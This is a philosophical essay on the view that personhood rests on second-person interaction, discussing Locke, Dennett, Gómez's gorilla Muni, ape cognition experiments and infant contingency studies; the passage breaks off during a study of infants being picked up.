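# Personhood as second-person interaction: the account and its critics

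## What it means to ground personhood in interaction

A theory of personhood explains what makes an individual a person. On the interaction account, it is the ability to take part in second-person interaction, an exchange in which each party addresses the other and responds to the other's responses. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez has defended this account for apes, and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has used dolphins to argue for a related view of how one mind knows another. The account's older rivals are property accounts and conferral views. On property accounts, a person is whatever has a certain inner feature, such as reason or self-awareness, whether or not it interacts. On conferral views, an individual is a person because others or a community treat it as one.

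A woman in a waiting room points to the chair next to a man and asks whether it is free. He looks up from his newspaper, sees that she is asking him, nods, and pulls his coat off the seat. She sits down.

The woman knows that she wants the chair without having to observe herself, which is a first-person relation to a mind. A receptionist across the room sees her point and works out that she wants to sit. This is a third-person relation, and the woman would behave the same way if the receptionist had been looking elsewhere. The man and the woman are in a second-person relation. She asks him a question, he nods to her, and each acts on what the other has just done, so if he had not looked up, she would have asked again, probably louder.

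Bransen (2008), in *Educatability*, similarly distinguishes an observer's point of view from a participant's, and argues that only a participant can understand what is unique about human beings. The interaction account makes the stronger claim that being a person consists in being able to take part, not just that taking part is a good way to find out that someone is a person.

Psychologists have terms for what happens between the man and the woman. In reciprocal contingency, each party's behaviour depends in real time on what the other has just done. A recorded announcement lacks it because it plays the same way whatever anyone in the room does. In joint attention, two individuals attend to the same thing, and each is aware that the other does. The man and the woman attend jointly to the chair, while two strangers who happen to stare at the same clock do not. Intersubjectivity is a broader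 term for two subjects sharing, or being mutually aware of, mental states such as attention or feeling.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others. The receptionist exercises it without interacting with anyone, so it cannot be the same as second-person interaction. It is harder to say whether interaction requires it. If the man has to form a belief about the woman's beliefs before he can answer her, then a creature with no idea of belief can never be a partner in interaction. But if he can simply see that she is addressing him, infants and some animals could be partners too.

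### Locke's definition and Dennett's six conditions

John Locke gives the classic property account in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). For Locke, a person is a thinking, intelligent being that has reason and reflection and can, through consciousness, consider itself as "the same thinking thing, in different times and places". This definition doesn't mention other people, so a castaway who had never met another human being would satisfy it if he could think about himself. Rodríguez Comellas (2026), in *Por qué todos los seres humanos son personas*, traces to Locke the view that a being is a person only if it already has reason and self-consciousness.

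Property accounts differ in how much they require for personhood. The philosopher Mark Rowlands requires very little. He argues that to have an experience is to experience something as something, with implicit expectations about what will happen to oneself, and that any animal that does so has a mental life unified enough for a person. Barone and Gomila (2016), in *In what sense are you a person?*, object that Rowlands offers no way to tell such awareness from low-level anticipation. For example, a dog gets ready to go out when its owner takes the leash, and one can describe this without mentioning self-awareness. The objection is fair, but it applies more widely than they allow, because a sceptic can describe the dog's part in an exchange with its owner in the same way.

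Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), gave a longer list than Locke's. Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, quotes and discusses the six conditions, which are in substance these:

1. Persons are rational.
2. Persons are beings to which others ascribe consciousness and other mental states, such as hopes and fears, that are about something.
3. Whether something counts as a person depends in some way on an attitude that others take toward it.
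4. Whatever others take that attitude toward must be able to reciprocate.
5. Persons can communicate verbally.
6. Persons are conscious in some special way, which philosophers sometimes identify with self-consciousness.

Dennett offers each of the six conditions as necessary for being a person in the moral sense, but he denies that they are jointly sufficient. Interpreted strictly, they describe an ideal that nothing fully meets, and any threshold below that ideal would be arbitrary.

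The conditions on rationality, mental states and the attitude of others pick out only what Dennett calls intentional systems, things whose behaviour people can explain or predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. This very large class includes chess computers and even a potted ivy that grows around a corner as though it wanted the light. Reciprocity narrows the class and brings in a second party. Dennett mentions the slogan that to be a person is to treat others as persons, but finds it rather uninformative. He explains reciprocity as second-order intentionality, which means having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. In his example, a dog goes to the door as if she wanted to be let out, then takes her master's chair when he gets up. Verbal communication also needs a second party, because telling someone something normally involves wanting them to believe it and to notice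 that they are being told.

Half of Dennett's list concerns how individuals deal with each other, but he analyzes reciprocity as second-order intentionality directed at others, which doesn't require interacting with them. A spy behind a one-way mirror can have beliefs about what the people in the next room believe without addressing any of them. This capacity is theory of mind, and the receptionist has it too. The interaction account takes the discarded slogan more literally and requires the ability to answer someone and be answered.

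Young thinks that even Dennett's version requires too much. He imagines Grundy, an intelligent, conscious and feeling creature who takes human beings for hostile automata, tries to kill them, and has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs. Young expects that people would still hold Grundy accountable and so would regard him as a person. If he is right, the interaction account also requires too much, since Grundy cannot address anybody. But part of Young's support comes from strict liability, under which an employer must pay for a worker's injury whatever the employer intended, and from an old legal practice of holding horses liable for throwing their riders. These facts about legal liability do not show that anyone would blame Grundy as they would blame a man who knew whom he was attacking. People can also lock up a dangerous creature without blaming it.

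### The metaphysical, moral and legal senses of "person"

The dispute over Grundy is hard to settle partly because "person" has more than one sense. In the metaphysical sense, a person is a kind of being, which Dennett roughly describes as an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent. *Personhood, Animals, and the Law* (2013) describes a person in the legal sense as a subject of rights and obligations, in contrast to a thing that someone may own, and traces this division to Roman law. Barone and Gomila point out that firms and associations are persons in law and animals are not, so a legal person need not be human or alive.

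The moral sense of "person" covers two ideas, and a being can fit one without fitting the other. For Dennett, a moral person is someone whom others can properly praise, blame and hold responsible. In the essay on animals and the law, it is a being to value for its own sake and never to use as a mere means. A newborn baby fits the second description but not Dennett's. Monsó draws the same distinction in commenting on Rowlands. The orthodox notion of a person picks out a precondition of moral agency, while Rowlands's picks out a precondition of moral patienthood. A moral patient has moral status, which means that it can itself be wronged.

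The interaction account is primarily about persons in the metaphysical sense, but its defenders usually want the moral sense to follow. Barone and Gomila hold that recognising individuals as persons means recognising that they have moral status and belong to a network of rights and duties, and that petitions to courts for the release of captive apes would therefore be legitimate. It takes a further premise to get from an ape's ability to take part in an exchange to the conclusion that caging it wrongs it, and another to conclude that a judge should order its release. Andrews (2020) supplies a premise for the moral step in *Ethical Implications of Animal Personhood and the Role for Science*. She treats "person" as a normative concept for beings who are due moral consideration because of their agential and social properties, and she thinks scientists can help to discover which beings have those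 properties. In her comment on Rowlands, she adds that many ethical theories grant moral status on the basis of psychological properties. Someone who accepts such a theory can infer moral status from the ability to interact. Being unable to interact does not imply lacking moral status, however, and Barone and Gomila themselves say that the law can protect animals without making them persons.

### The definition and three ways to read it

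On this account, an individual is a person if and only if it can take part in second-person interaction. Barone and Gomila come close to this definition. Their basic criterion is "being able to engage in intersubjective interactions", and they add that a special kind of mutual awareness is crucial. They draw on Gómez's statement that people understand others as persons because they are "capable of engaging with them in specific patterns of intersubjective interaction". Taken alone, that statement is about how people come to understand others as persons, and the claim that this capacity is what makes someone a person goes further.

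A critic may wonder whether this is just one more property account, since an ability is itself a feature of the individual who has it. But no one can exercise the ability to address and answer others without a partner, whereas reason and self-awareness, as Locke describes them, can operate in a mind that is alone. Barone and Gomila also argue from child development against separating self-awareness from interaction. They say children become aware of themselves and of others together, so the self exists only in relation. If so, Locke's castaway could never have learned to think about himself. However, this argument concerns how self-awareness begins. A woman who learned it from her parents may keep it through years of solitude, just as she keeps her native language.

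The phrase "able to take part" can be read in three ways, and the example of someone asleep shows how they differ. Suppose the man in the waiting room has dozed off.

If the account requires actual interaction, he stopped being a person when he fell asleep, or even earlier, when he went back to his newspaper. He becomes one again when somebody wakes him and he replies. Hardly anyone will accept that personhood lapses several times a day. On this reading, other people could also end his personhood by ignoring him.

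If the capacity for interaction is enough for personhood, a man is still a person while he sleeps. He can answer questions in the same sense that a sleeping pianist can play the piano. Both already have the ability, whereas a child who might one day take piano lessons cannot yet play. This reading leaves hard cases, such as a deep coma from which a patient may or may not recover.

The remaining reading grounds personhood in membership of a kind that normally has the capacity to interact. On this reading the sleeper is a person because he is human and human beings normally interact, and he would remain one even if he could never wake again. The idea is old in property accounts. Woodward (2024) quotes the late Roman philosopher Boethius, for whom a person is "an individual substance of a rational nature". An individual can have a nature without exercising it. Rodríguez Comellas defends a position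 of this type for all human beings. Following the philosopher Robert Spaemann, he argues that there are no potential persons, that persons have capacities that belong to their nature, and that a human being who loses a function remains a person.

Barone and Gomila's criterion for personhood is a capacity, which is the natural way to read the account. Yet they close by saying that only some nonhuman species count as persons, which applies the criterion to species rather than individuals. An ape that had lost every ability to respond would be a person if its species is what matters, but not if its own capacity is. Both answers can't be right, and judging by the individual's own capacity means deciding the hard cases one by one.

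In *Personhood and Animals* (2008), the Finnish philosopher Elisa Aaltola sorts theories of personhood in a partly similar way, into perfectionist, humanistic and interactive approaches. She prefers the interactive approach. Perfectionist approaches, which include Locke's definition, tie personhood to highly developed mental capacities, while humanistic approaches tie it to being human. Aaltola returns to interaction in *Personhood, Interaction and Skepticism* (2013), where she also discusses scepticism about other minds.

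Aaltola (2010), in *Three standard arguments against the individual value of non-human animals*, criticises the use of capacities and of humanity to deny that animals have value in themselves. According to Rodríguez Comellas, she argues that higher cognitive capacities do not separate human beings from other animals, because some human beings lack them and some animals have them. Against the appeal to species, she gives the example of Matilda, who does not count as moderately musical merely because most members of her species are. The example is equally an objection to reading the interaction account in terms of kinds. Aaltola also rejects the argument from special relations, which holds that human beings owe more to one another because they form closer bonds with their own species. That argument is only superficially similar to the interaction account, since it starts from whom people happen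 to favour, and people can form bonds with animals as well.

### What makes the account objective

"Objective" here means that personhood depends on what individuals do and can do, not on anyone's decision to treat them as persons. It does not mean that someone could be a person in isolation. Similarly, whether two people are playing tennis is a fact about the pair and does not depend on a spectator's approval.

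Dennett raised the alternative when he asked whether "person" might work like "chic". People are chic if they can get others who consider themselves chic to consider them chic, and there is no further fact to be right about. Dennett wrote that being a person is certainly something like that, and that if it were no more than that, people would have to reconsider the importance they give to the concept. In reply, Young distinguishes being a person in fact from being one because of a stance that others adopt. The Jews of Nazi Germany were persons in fact, whatever attitude their rulers took. A pure conferral view has difficulty accounting for this, because it makes the victims' status depend on the people around them. On the interaction account, a persecutor who refuses to speak to his victims does not change what they are able to do.

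Philosophers have also taken positions in between. Laitinen, in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, counts actual recognition by others as part of full personhood, but holds that an individual's capacities ground the basic demands about how to treat it, and that recognition is a response to those demands. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026), by contrast, take a relational approach that reverses the order of most Western ethics, which works out how one ought to treat a being from what the being is.

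An account that grounds personhood in what individuals do and can do has to rely on behaviour as its evidence, and both standard objections start there. The objection from simulation is that something with no mind could produce all the behaviour the interaction account requires. The objection from breadth is that the account counts many beings as persons that are not. The obvious repairs create new problems. A defender can require real awareness behind the behaviour, but then personhood depends largely on an inner feature and the account moves back toward Locke. Or the defender can require a richer kind of exchange, with language or explicit beliefs about beliefs, but that excludes human infants as well as cats.

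## The gorilla that asks for help and Gómez's argument that apes are persons

In the early 1980s, Muni, a young gorilla at Madrid Zoo, learned to do something very like asking a person to open a door. Juan Carlos Gómez, who studied her there, later argued that apes are persons.

### Muni and the closed door

Muni, a gorilla born wild in Equatorial Guinea, came to the zoo for veterinary treatment after poachers wounded her. Once she recovered, people raised her by hand in the zoo's nursery, where they bottle-fed her, gave her toys and sometimes dressed her in nappies and clothes. The researchers were part of the team that looked after her. During her first year at the zoo, she spent about eight hours a day with human adults. Later she lived with other orphaned gorillas of about her age, but still spent a few hours with people on a few days each week. Gómez (2010), in *The Emergence of Eye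 Contact as an Intersubjective Signal*, looks back at the period when she was between 6 and 30 months old and compares how she learned to use tools with how she learned to use people.

The gorilla used both to solve the same sort of problem. If she could not reach a door latch, she could lean a pole against the wall and climb it, looking back and forth between pole, wall and latch until the pole stood firm. Her first attempts with tools all failed, but five months later about 90% succeeded because she had become better at handling objects.

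Her first attempts with people, at 13 months, looked like more tool use. She pushed and dragged a person in the direction she needed, as though he were a heavy box. By 20 months she would gently start the movement and wait for the person to carry it out. By 29 months she was leading people, or just their hands, to the right place while making eye contact with them.

Muni's more refined method of asking did not work better. At every stage people helped her less than 40% of the time. They had already helped her when she was clumsy, as adults do with small children, and they kept refusing her forbidden food or the researcher's notebook however she asked. But they refused differently. Someone she merely dragged might pull free and do nothing more, while someone she asked with eye contact tended to look back at her, say "No", gesture, and perhaps fasten the latch more tightly.

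Gómez uses this result against what he calls lean accounts, on which Muni simply learned which actions bring rewards. A rat will learn to press a lever only when a light is on, if food comes only then, and Muni might have looked into people's eyes to check for a similar signal or to produce one. But a rat has no reason to learn about a light that doesn't affect whether it gets food, and eye contact didn't affect how often Muni got help. It did make her more likely to be told yes or no, so she could find out whether her request had gone unnoticed or been refused. The eyes also play no part in opening the latch, so an animal that was just monitoring a tool would watch the hand.

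Two further facts support Gómez. First, great apes generally make silent visual gestures when the recipient is looking, but they gesture by touch whether or not the recipient is looking. Muni's gesture was a touch, so a keeper would have felt it without meeting her eyes. Second, some children with autism lead people by the hand in much the same way without coordinating the gesture with eye contact, so leading someone by the hand does not automatically involve eye contact.

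The case against a lean account is still weaker than the contrast with tools suggests. A caregiver's attention may itself reward an orphan raised among people, so simple learning could explain why she kept doing whatever made them look back and talk. The comparison also covers different ages. If the keepers became stricter as Muni grew while eye contact made them more willing, the two effects would cancel out and her success rate would look flat. Gómez expected human children to be refused as often, but he knew of no study that had counted their refusals. He reports Muni's results as percentages, without the number of requests.

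A more important gap for the interaction account is that the figures show how people answered Muni but not how she responded to their answers. Second-person interaction requires each party to respond to the other's responses. The best evidence that Muni did so would be a record of whether she gave up, asked somebody else, or tried another way after each "No".

### Grice's nested intentions and the gorilla's look

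The look matters because of an analysis of meaning that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1957, which distinguishes telling someone something from merely getting them to believe it. A dinner guest who wants to go home can yawn on purpose and hope his host will think he is tired. Or he can catch the host's eye and tap his watch. The yawn works only if the host doesn't realize it is deliberate, whereas the tap works because she sees what he is trying to do.

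For Grice, then, the guest who taps his watch has an intention about an intention. He wants the host to let him go, and he intends her to recognise that he wants this. On the same analysis, Muni wants the keeper to open the door and intends him to recognise that she wants it. For her communication to be fully open, she must also intend him to recognise that second intention, and so on. Adults can follow a few of these layers with effort, but apes and human infants probably cannot form such thoughts. It seems, then, that either Muni wasn't really communicating or apes understand minds far better than most psychologists think.

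Gómez rejects both. When two individuals look each other in the eye, each attends to the other's attention. Putting this into words produces an endless sentence, in which I attend to you attending to me attending to you, but only the description is nested. Two people shaking hands each grip a hand that is gripping theirs, without having to think about it in nested terms. Gómez proposes that eye contact makes attention mutual in the same direct way, through a specialised mechanism that is closer to an emotion than to reasoning. He therefore opposes "rich" accounts of apes and infants as well as lean ones. *Intentionality in the second person* similarly suggests that the exchange between two organisms contains Grice's structure implicitly, because two lines of attention or purpose meet in it. These ideas belong to a wider movement, which Gómez (2023) dates to 1996, when some psychologists objected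 to the theory that children come to understand minds by gradually combining a first-person with a third-person perspective.

The proposal explains openness well, since after eye contact neither party can easily pretend not to have noticed the other. But openness is not enough for communication. A deer and a wolf that lock eyes also attend to each other's attention, yet the deer isn't telling the wolf anything. Muni also used a gesture, and her hand on the keeper's hand gave their mutual attention something to be about. Grice's analysis further requires that Muni intend the keeper to recognise what she wants, and eye contact can produce that recognition without showing that she intended it. Her gradual change of method is some evidence that she did, since she began making eye contact even though it didn't get any more doors opened.

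### The argument of "Are Apes Persons?"

Gómez drew the philosophical conclusion in an essay of 1998, which *The Animal Ethics Reader* reprinted as *Are Apes Persons?* (2008). Reconstructed with the help of his later work on Muni, the argument goes like this:

1. People understand others as persons because they can engage with them in certain patterns of intersubjective interaction, which include emotional and expressive behaviour.
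2. To take part in these patterns, one has to treat the other as a subject, someone who attends and can respond. One does not need thoughts about thoughts.
3. Apes take part in such patterns, as Muni did when she led a keeper by the hand and looked him in the eye.
4. So apes treat others as subjects, and people can engage with apes in the way in which they engage with persons.
5. Whoever can engage with others in this way is a person.
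6. So apes are persons.

The first premise paraphrases the sentence that Barone and Gomila quote from the essay, and the second and third rest on the 2010 paper. The fifth premise is the interaction account itself. The first cannot replace it, because a feature by which people recognise something need not be what makes it that thing. People recognise gold by its colour, for example, but pyrite has nearly the same colour.

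A defender might try to drop the fifth premise by arguing that only a subject can treat others as subjects. Muni, for example, could not have shared her attention if she had had none. That is plausible, but it shows only that apes are subjects. Many people who would never call a cat a person would agree that it is a subject, in the sense that it sees, wants and feels things.

A better defence shifts the burden of proof to the critic. If people treat each other as persons because they can address each other and get answers, and an ape can be addressed and can answer, then anyone who denies that the ape is a person should name the missing feature and explain why it matters so much. This does not settle the question, since a critic may well have such a feature in mind.

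Gómez's own work makes the fourth step harder to use. In *Joint Attention and the Notion of Subject* (2010), he proposes that joint attention rests on a sensorimotor notion of others as subjects, meaning a grasp of them in perception and action. But he also argues that apes, typically developing children and children with autism have different types of joint attention, which rest on different notions of the other as a subject. If that is right, "treats others as subjects" covers several abilities, and a defender has to say which of them is enough for personhood and give a reason other than that apes have it, since that would be circular.

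The word "person" can also shift its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. *Aping Persons* (1993), from the collection *The Great Ape Project*, distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word from an evaluative one. The first four steps only describe what apes and people do together. Reading the conclusion as a demand to let apes out of their cages adds a moral premise, of the kind Andrews supplies.

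### Mitchell's demand for recognition of recognition

In *Humans, Nonhumans and Personhood*, from the same 1993 collection, the psychologist Robert Mitchell had already argued that I am a person only if at some point in my development I recognise that you recognise that I have consciousness. He thinks Dennett's conditions set out this requirement and others in an orderly scheme, and he concludes that great apes are not persons in the full sense.

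Mitchell doubts that apes are persons even though he thinks they can communicate intentionally. Chantek, an orangutan who had learned signs, once asked for milk without using the sign for it. He handed his caregiver two of the things she needed to prepare his formula and stared at the place where the remaining ingredient was. Mitchell counts this as communication in Grice's sense, because Chantek acted out part of a familiar routine and intended her to see what it stood for. He also describes a chimpanzee that put on a friendly face to lure another within reach and then attacked. He thinks an animal that does this must keep two descriptions of its action in mind, the real one for itself and a false one for its victim.

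Mitchell thinks chimpanzees lack reflective self-awareness, which lets a person see herself as others see her and judge herself by what she sees. Recognising oneself in a mirror is not enough, because a chimpanzee may know that the face is its own without having any idea of what it would like to be. Chimpanzees do plan. One carried hay out of her indoor enclosure for warmth after finding it cold outside the day before. But Mitchell thinks they can plan only for a day or a night, not for a whole life, and cannot give reasons for what they do. He therefore thinks that nobody can hold a chimpanzee responsible for killing.

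Gómez and Mitchell disagree more about what a person is than about what apes can do. When Muni checked whether the keeper was looking at her, she did something close to recognising another's recognition, but she did it perceptually, and probably without having a concept of consciousness or judging herself. Mitchell requires both because he wants persons to be accountable. That is a good reason to deny that apes are moral agents, but a poorer reason to deny that they are persons in the metaphysical sense, since a one-year-old child cannot give reasons either. The phrase "at some point in my development" lets him treat the child differently from the ape, but then the child's standing, like that of the child who might one day take piano lessons, depends on what it will become.

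Mitchell compares apes with young children and concludes that apes should be guaranteed their lives and freedom from torture. He calls them ends in themselves. He hesitates only over liberty, because apes that kill or stray into human territory would have the standing of persons without the responsibilities.

### Experiments on chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos

A claim about apes in general needs evidence from more than one gorilla. In *The Implications of the Second-Person Perspective for Personhood*, Barone, Isern-Mas and Pérez-Manrique (2022) review the experimental evidence and conclude that some non-human primates could count as persons.

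The experiment closest to Muni's situation is a 2004 study by Josep Call and colleagues. An experimenter failed to give chimpanzees food, either because he was unwilling or because he was unable to. The chimpanzees showed more frustration and left sooner when he was unwilling, so they were reacting to more than the missing food. A simpler explanation is still possible, since teasing and fumbling look different and a captive animal may have learned which of them usually ends in a meal. A later study of capuchin monkeys weakens that explanation. The monkeys drew the same distinction when human hands held back the food, but not when an apparatus did. The capuchin result also means that if this sort of sensitivity makes an individual a person, apes are probably not the only persons.

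Barone and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an experimenter marked one box on purpose to show where food was and dropped the marker on another box by accident. Chimpanzees and orangutans chose the deliberately marked box. In the wild, chimpanzees that find a snake seem more likely to warn group members who don't know about it than those who do. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) report that bonobos similarly point for a partner who doesn't know something that they know.

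Most of these experiments pair an ape with a human who controls the food. How apes behave with each other is better evidence that interaction is part of their own lives. Chimpanzees signal play with special facial expressions and moderate their strength to suit their partner, especially when an adult plays with a juvenile. Heesen and colleagues (2021) studied the signals apes use to enter and leave joint activities. The signals for leaving are particularly informative. A woman who says "right, I'd better go" before she hangs up the phone could end the call without saying it, but she treats the other person as someone to whom an abrupt end would matter. An ape's signal may have a simpler explanation, such as a habit that prevents fights.

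Psychologists have argued much more about whether apes understand false beliefs, the usual test for theory of mind. Early experiments, in which apes competed or cooperated for food, mostly found that they did not. Then in 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed 40 great apes films of a human and a person in a gorilla costume. In one scene, as The Scientist's *Apes Seem Capable of Inferring Others’ Thoughts* describes it, the costumed figure seems to attack the human and then hides in one of two haystacks. Eye tracking showed that the apes tended to look where the human would search if he acted on his false belief, even though the apes knew the figure had gone.

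Perhaps the apes had only learned a rule, such as that people search where they last saw something. Discover Wildlife reports that researchers from St Andrews and Kyoto tried to exclude this kind of explanation by using the apes' own experience. They gave apes a barrier that was either opaque or see-through but looked the same from a distance, then showed them films of someone hiding objects behind such a barrier. The apes couldn't tell from the films what the actor could see, so they had to work it out from whether they had been able to see through the barrier themselves.

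Barone and colleagues remain unconvinced that apes attribute beliefs. They think an ape could pass the tests by tracking where an object is and what the other individual has seen and is trying to do. They also cite critics who want further studies.

The outcome matters less to the interaction account than one might expect. An ape watching a film is in the same position as the receptionist. Perfect scores would show that apes have theory of mind, but not that they can be partners. Even if every ape failed, Muni's requests would still be real, provided Gómez is right that eye contact doesn't require beliefs about beliefs.

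### Tomasello's denial that apes share attention

The psychologist Michael Tomasello worked on several of these experiments, including Call's, and grants that apes understand a good deal about what others see and want. But he denies that apes have shared intentionality, the ability to form a "we" whose members pursue a goal or attend to something together. According to Gómez, Tomasello and colleagues hold that an ape that points at food may simply want to make someone fetch it. In their view, the ape understands at most that others have aims regarding objects, not that they have communicative intentions, and it doesn't enter into true joint attention.

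Tomasello gives a deeper reason in his book *Becoming Human*. According to van Mazijk, in *Do great apes switch perspectives?*, Tomasello holds that joint attention requires both parties to understand that they are attending to the same thing and that each has a perspective on it. On this theory, apes can imagine what another individual sees, hears or knows, but they don't think about their own view while doing so and can't hold both views in mind at once. They switch from one view to the other without having the idea of a perspective.

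Van Mazijk replies with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between what a mind explicitly thinks about and what operates in its experience without such attention. A chimpanzee that takes the larger of two plates of bananas does not reflect on the relation "larger than", yet the relation guides its choice. In the same way, a chimpanzee may see where a rival thinks food is hidden and get there first. To do this, it must connect the rival's view with its own in some way. So apes have some sense of perspective, even if they never explicitly compare perspectives.

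Gómez makes the same kind of argument against Grice. I think this one succeeds against the claim that apes have no sense of perspective at all.

It does much less to show that apes share anything. Van Mazijk accepts that following someone's gaze doesn't involve thinking that "we" are looking at something together, and the rival in his example may not know that anyone is watching.

Some apes seem to want company in what they are doing, which is more direct evidence against Tomasello. Luef and Heschl (2017), in *Triadic interactions with tools in a gorilla*, acknowledge that apes mostly communicate with humans to demand things, but they describe a zoo gorilla that was apparently trying to engage visitors in an exchange involving tools. Muni, too, offered people objects and held out her arm to regulate cooperative activities as well as to get things. *Primates, motion and emotion* goes further,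 finding no good grounds for denying joint attention and intersubjectivity to the other great apes. It attributes the denial to questionable assumptions about how mind and behaviour are related, and to neglect of emotion and movement. Demuru, Clay and Norscia, in *What makes us apes?*, are more cautious. They distinguish cognitive from emotional components of intersubjectivity and note how little researchers know about its evolution. A few episodes cannot show that apes share attention as readily as people do.

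The interaction account may not require apes to have shared intentionality. The woman in the waiting room also wants something, the chair, and she and the man have no joint project beyond her question and his answer. If their exchange counts as second-person interaction, it is hard to see why a gorilla's request that gets a reply would not. A defender could exclude apes by adding shared intentionality to the definition. But Tomasello holds that young infants also lack a sense of perspective, so the stricter definition might exclude them too.

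### Whether human rearing explains the result

Muni grew up among people who fed her, played with her and answered her. A critic could argue that these people taught her to interact as humans do, and that her requests therefore show the effects of human care rather than the nature of gorillas.

This point has some merit, because apes in the wild do not naturally point, while captive ones often do. The University of Sussex's research page *Chimpanzees* describes how Dave Leavens saw a chimpanzee named Clint point to a grape outside his enclosure in 1994, when the prevailing theory held that only humans point. The Sussex researchers conclude that chimpanzees develop pointing when their circumstances call for it. Captivity can create that need, because a captive ape can see food it cannot reach and people who can reach it. Muni faced a similar problem with the closed door, whereas a wild gorilla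 seldom needs anyone to open anything.

However, human rearing is unlikely to explain everything. Genty, Breuer and colleagues (2009), in *Gestural communication of the gorilla (Gorilla gorilla)*, observed social groups of gorillas at three captive sites and one in Africa. They collected 9,540 cases of possible gesture use and applied strict criteria to identify the intentional ones. Gorillas that live with other gorillas also gesture, so Muni's nursery probably gave a new form to an ability her species already has, and gave her new partners to use it with.

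The reading of the account one adopts also matters. If personhood is a capacity of the individual, it makes no difference that Muni acquired hers from people, since human children do too. But on this reading, Muni's success doesn't show that a wild gorilla that has never learned to ask anyone for help is a person. That depends on how the wild gorilla deals with other gorillas, and an hour of play between two of them is better evidence of this than anything Muni did with a door.

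## Infants and caregivers before language

A three-month-old baby fails almost every test of personhood in property accounts. He cannot reason, speak, or think of himself as the same being at different times, so he is not a person by Locke's definition and does not meet most of Dennett's conditions. Even a theory based on second-person interaction can exclude him. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that persons make demands on each other and answer for what they do. If a man steps on a woman's foot, for example, she can demand that he move, and he can accept that he must. Barone and colleagues object that Darwall's theory also requires each party to recognise the other's right to make demands, which excludes infants and animals.

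Babies seem to hold something like conversations. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, describe early recordings in which mothers asked their 2-month-olds things like "You going to be a good boy today?" and the babies cooed or grunted back, with little overlap between their voices. If this is second-person interaction, then the interaction account implies that a baby is a person long before his first word.

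A sceptic will say that only the mother is taking turns. She leaves a gap, the baby happens to make a noise, and she treats the noise as a reply. To find out what the baby contributes, psychologists have interfered with the mother's side of the exchange.

### When the mother stops responding

Edward Tronick and colleagues described the still-face procedure in 1978. A mother plays with her baby face to face as she would at home. Then, on instruction, she goes still and looks at him with a neutral expression, without talking or touching him, before she starts playing again. Researchers film the baby and compare how much he looks at her, smiles and frets in each phase.

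Terrace and colleagues report that from 2 months babies reliably look and smile less while their mother keeps her face still. Babies also show negative emotions and anxiety, according to a 1996 study by Weinberg and Tronick that Barone and colleagues cite. Even newborns seem to mind a still face. In *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017) twice tested 84 babies who were no more than four days old. Both times the babies looked away and cried more during the still phase, and they kept looking away afterwards.

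When a mother goes still, she stops responding, but she also stops smiling, moving and speaking, so her baby might simply dislike a blank, silent face.

### Live and replayed mothers

In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen found a way to remove a mother's responses to her baby while keeping her face lively. The mother and baby play over closed-circuit television, seeing and hearing each other live, while the equipment records the mother. Later the baby's screen shows the recording instead of the live picture. He sees the same expressions in the same order and hears the same voice, but his mother is now smiling at a coo from several minutes ago, whatever he is doing at the moment. If he behaves differently during the replay, the likely reason is that her behaviour no longer depends on his, and that dependence is one half of reciprocal contingency.

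Murray and Trevarthen tested only four 2-month-olds, who looked significantly less at their mothers during a replay than during live play, according to *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research*. The babies also became upset. Critics replied that babies get fussier the longer a session lasts, and the replay came after the live play.

Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds*, answered this by adding a second live period and switching between live and recorded video without a visible break. During the recording, the 2-month-olds looked and smiled less and frowned more. When the mother came back live, seven of the ten babies cheered up, which tired babies would not have done.

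Other teams have failed to find the effect at this age. Terrace and colleagues treat it as established by 4 months and as present earlier only in some studies. Braarud and Stormark (2006), in *Expression of negative affect during face-to-face interaction*, offer a possible explanation for the failures. They divided babies aged 2 to 4 months into a calmer half and a more distressed half. The calmer babies looked more at their mothers than at other things when the picture was live but not when it was a replay. The distressed babies showed no such difference. However, Braarud and Stormark sorted the babies by how they felt during the experiment itself, so a baby could have been placed in the distressed group because the replay upset it badly.

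A replay also repeats what the baby has already seen, a problem that the second live period does not remove. A baby who has already watched his mother make these faces may be bored, and may perk up when she does something new. Henning and Striano, in *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, avoided this repetition by delaying the mother's picture and voice by one second, so she was still responding to her baby, only late. Babies of 3 and 6 months looked at her 57.9% of the time when she was live and 41.9% when she was delayed. They smiled and vocalised about as much in both conditions, so the delay made them less attentive without making them unhappy.

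The evidence that babies notice whether someone is responding to them is therefore good at 3 months and weaker at 2. It is also a fair answer to the sceptic, because the recorded mother is as warm as she was before, and the baby would have no reason to behave differently if the conversation had been entirely her doing.

### Measuring contingency in ordinary play

Researchers can also measure reciprocal contingency without disturbing mother or baby. They film the two together, rate each face second by second, and calculate whether what one has just done helps predict what the other does next. Terrace and colleagues describe such a study of 132 pairs, with babies aged 4 months. The mother's behavior helped predict the baby's, and vice versa, for facial expression, tone of voice, gaze and head position.

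Mothers adjusted to their babies more than babies adjusted to them. In another study that Terrace and colleagues review, mothers who answered their babies' sounds promptly at 1 month had babies who answered more promptly at 2 months. But a baby's promptness did not predict the mother's later behaviour, so mothers seem to lead their babies into taking turns.

Two parties still interact when one does more of the adjusting. A tennis coach who puts every ball within a beginner's reach is still playing tennis with him, provided that he hits some of them back. But the baby's share grows gradually, as the beginner's does, whereas on the interaction account an individual either is or is not able to take part. These figures don't show where in the first months to draw that line.

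Prediction alone is also weaker evidence than an experiment. If a slammed door startled a mother and then her baby, her expression would predict his even though neither had responded to the other.

### Getting ready to be picked up

A baby who thrashes or goes limp is hard to lift, so he has a part to play in being picked up. Reddy, Markova and Wallot (2013), in *Anticipatory Adjustments to Being Picked Up in Infancy*, laid eighteen 3-month-olds on a mat with about a thousand pressure sensors and filmed them. Each mother chatted to her baby, reached for him, then took hold of his chest and lifted him.

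During the chat, only two babies made the adjustments the researchers were looking for, such as stiffening their legs or spreading their arms to make room for her hands. Twelve did so as her arms approached, so most babies began to get ready before she touched them. After the touch, 14 made the adjustments, and the number thrashing fell to three, from 13 during the approach.

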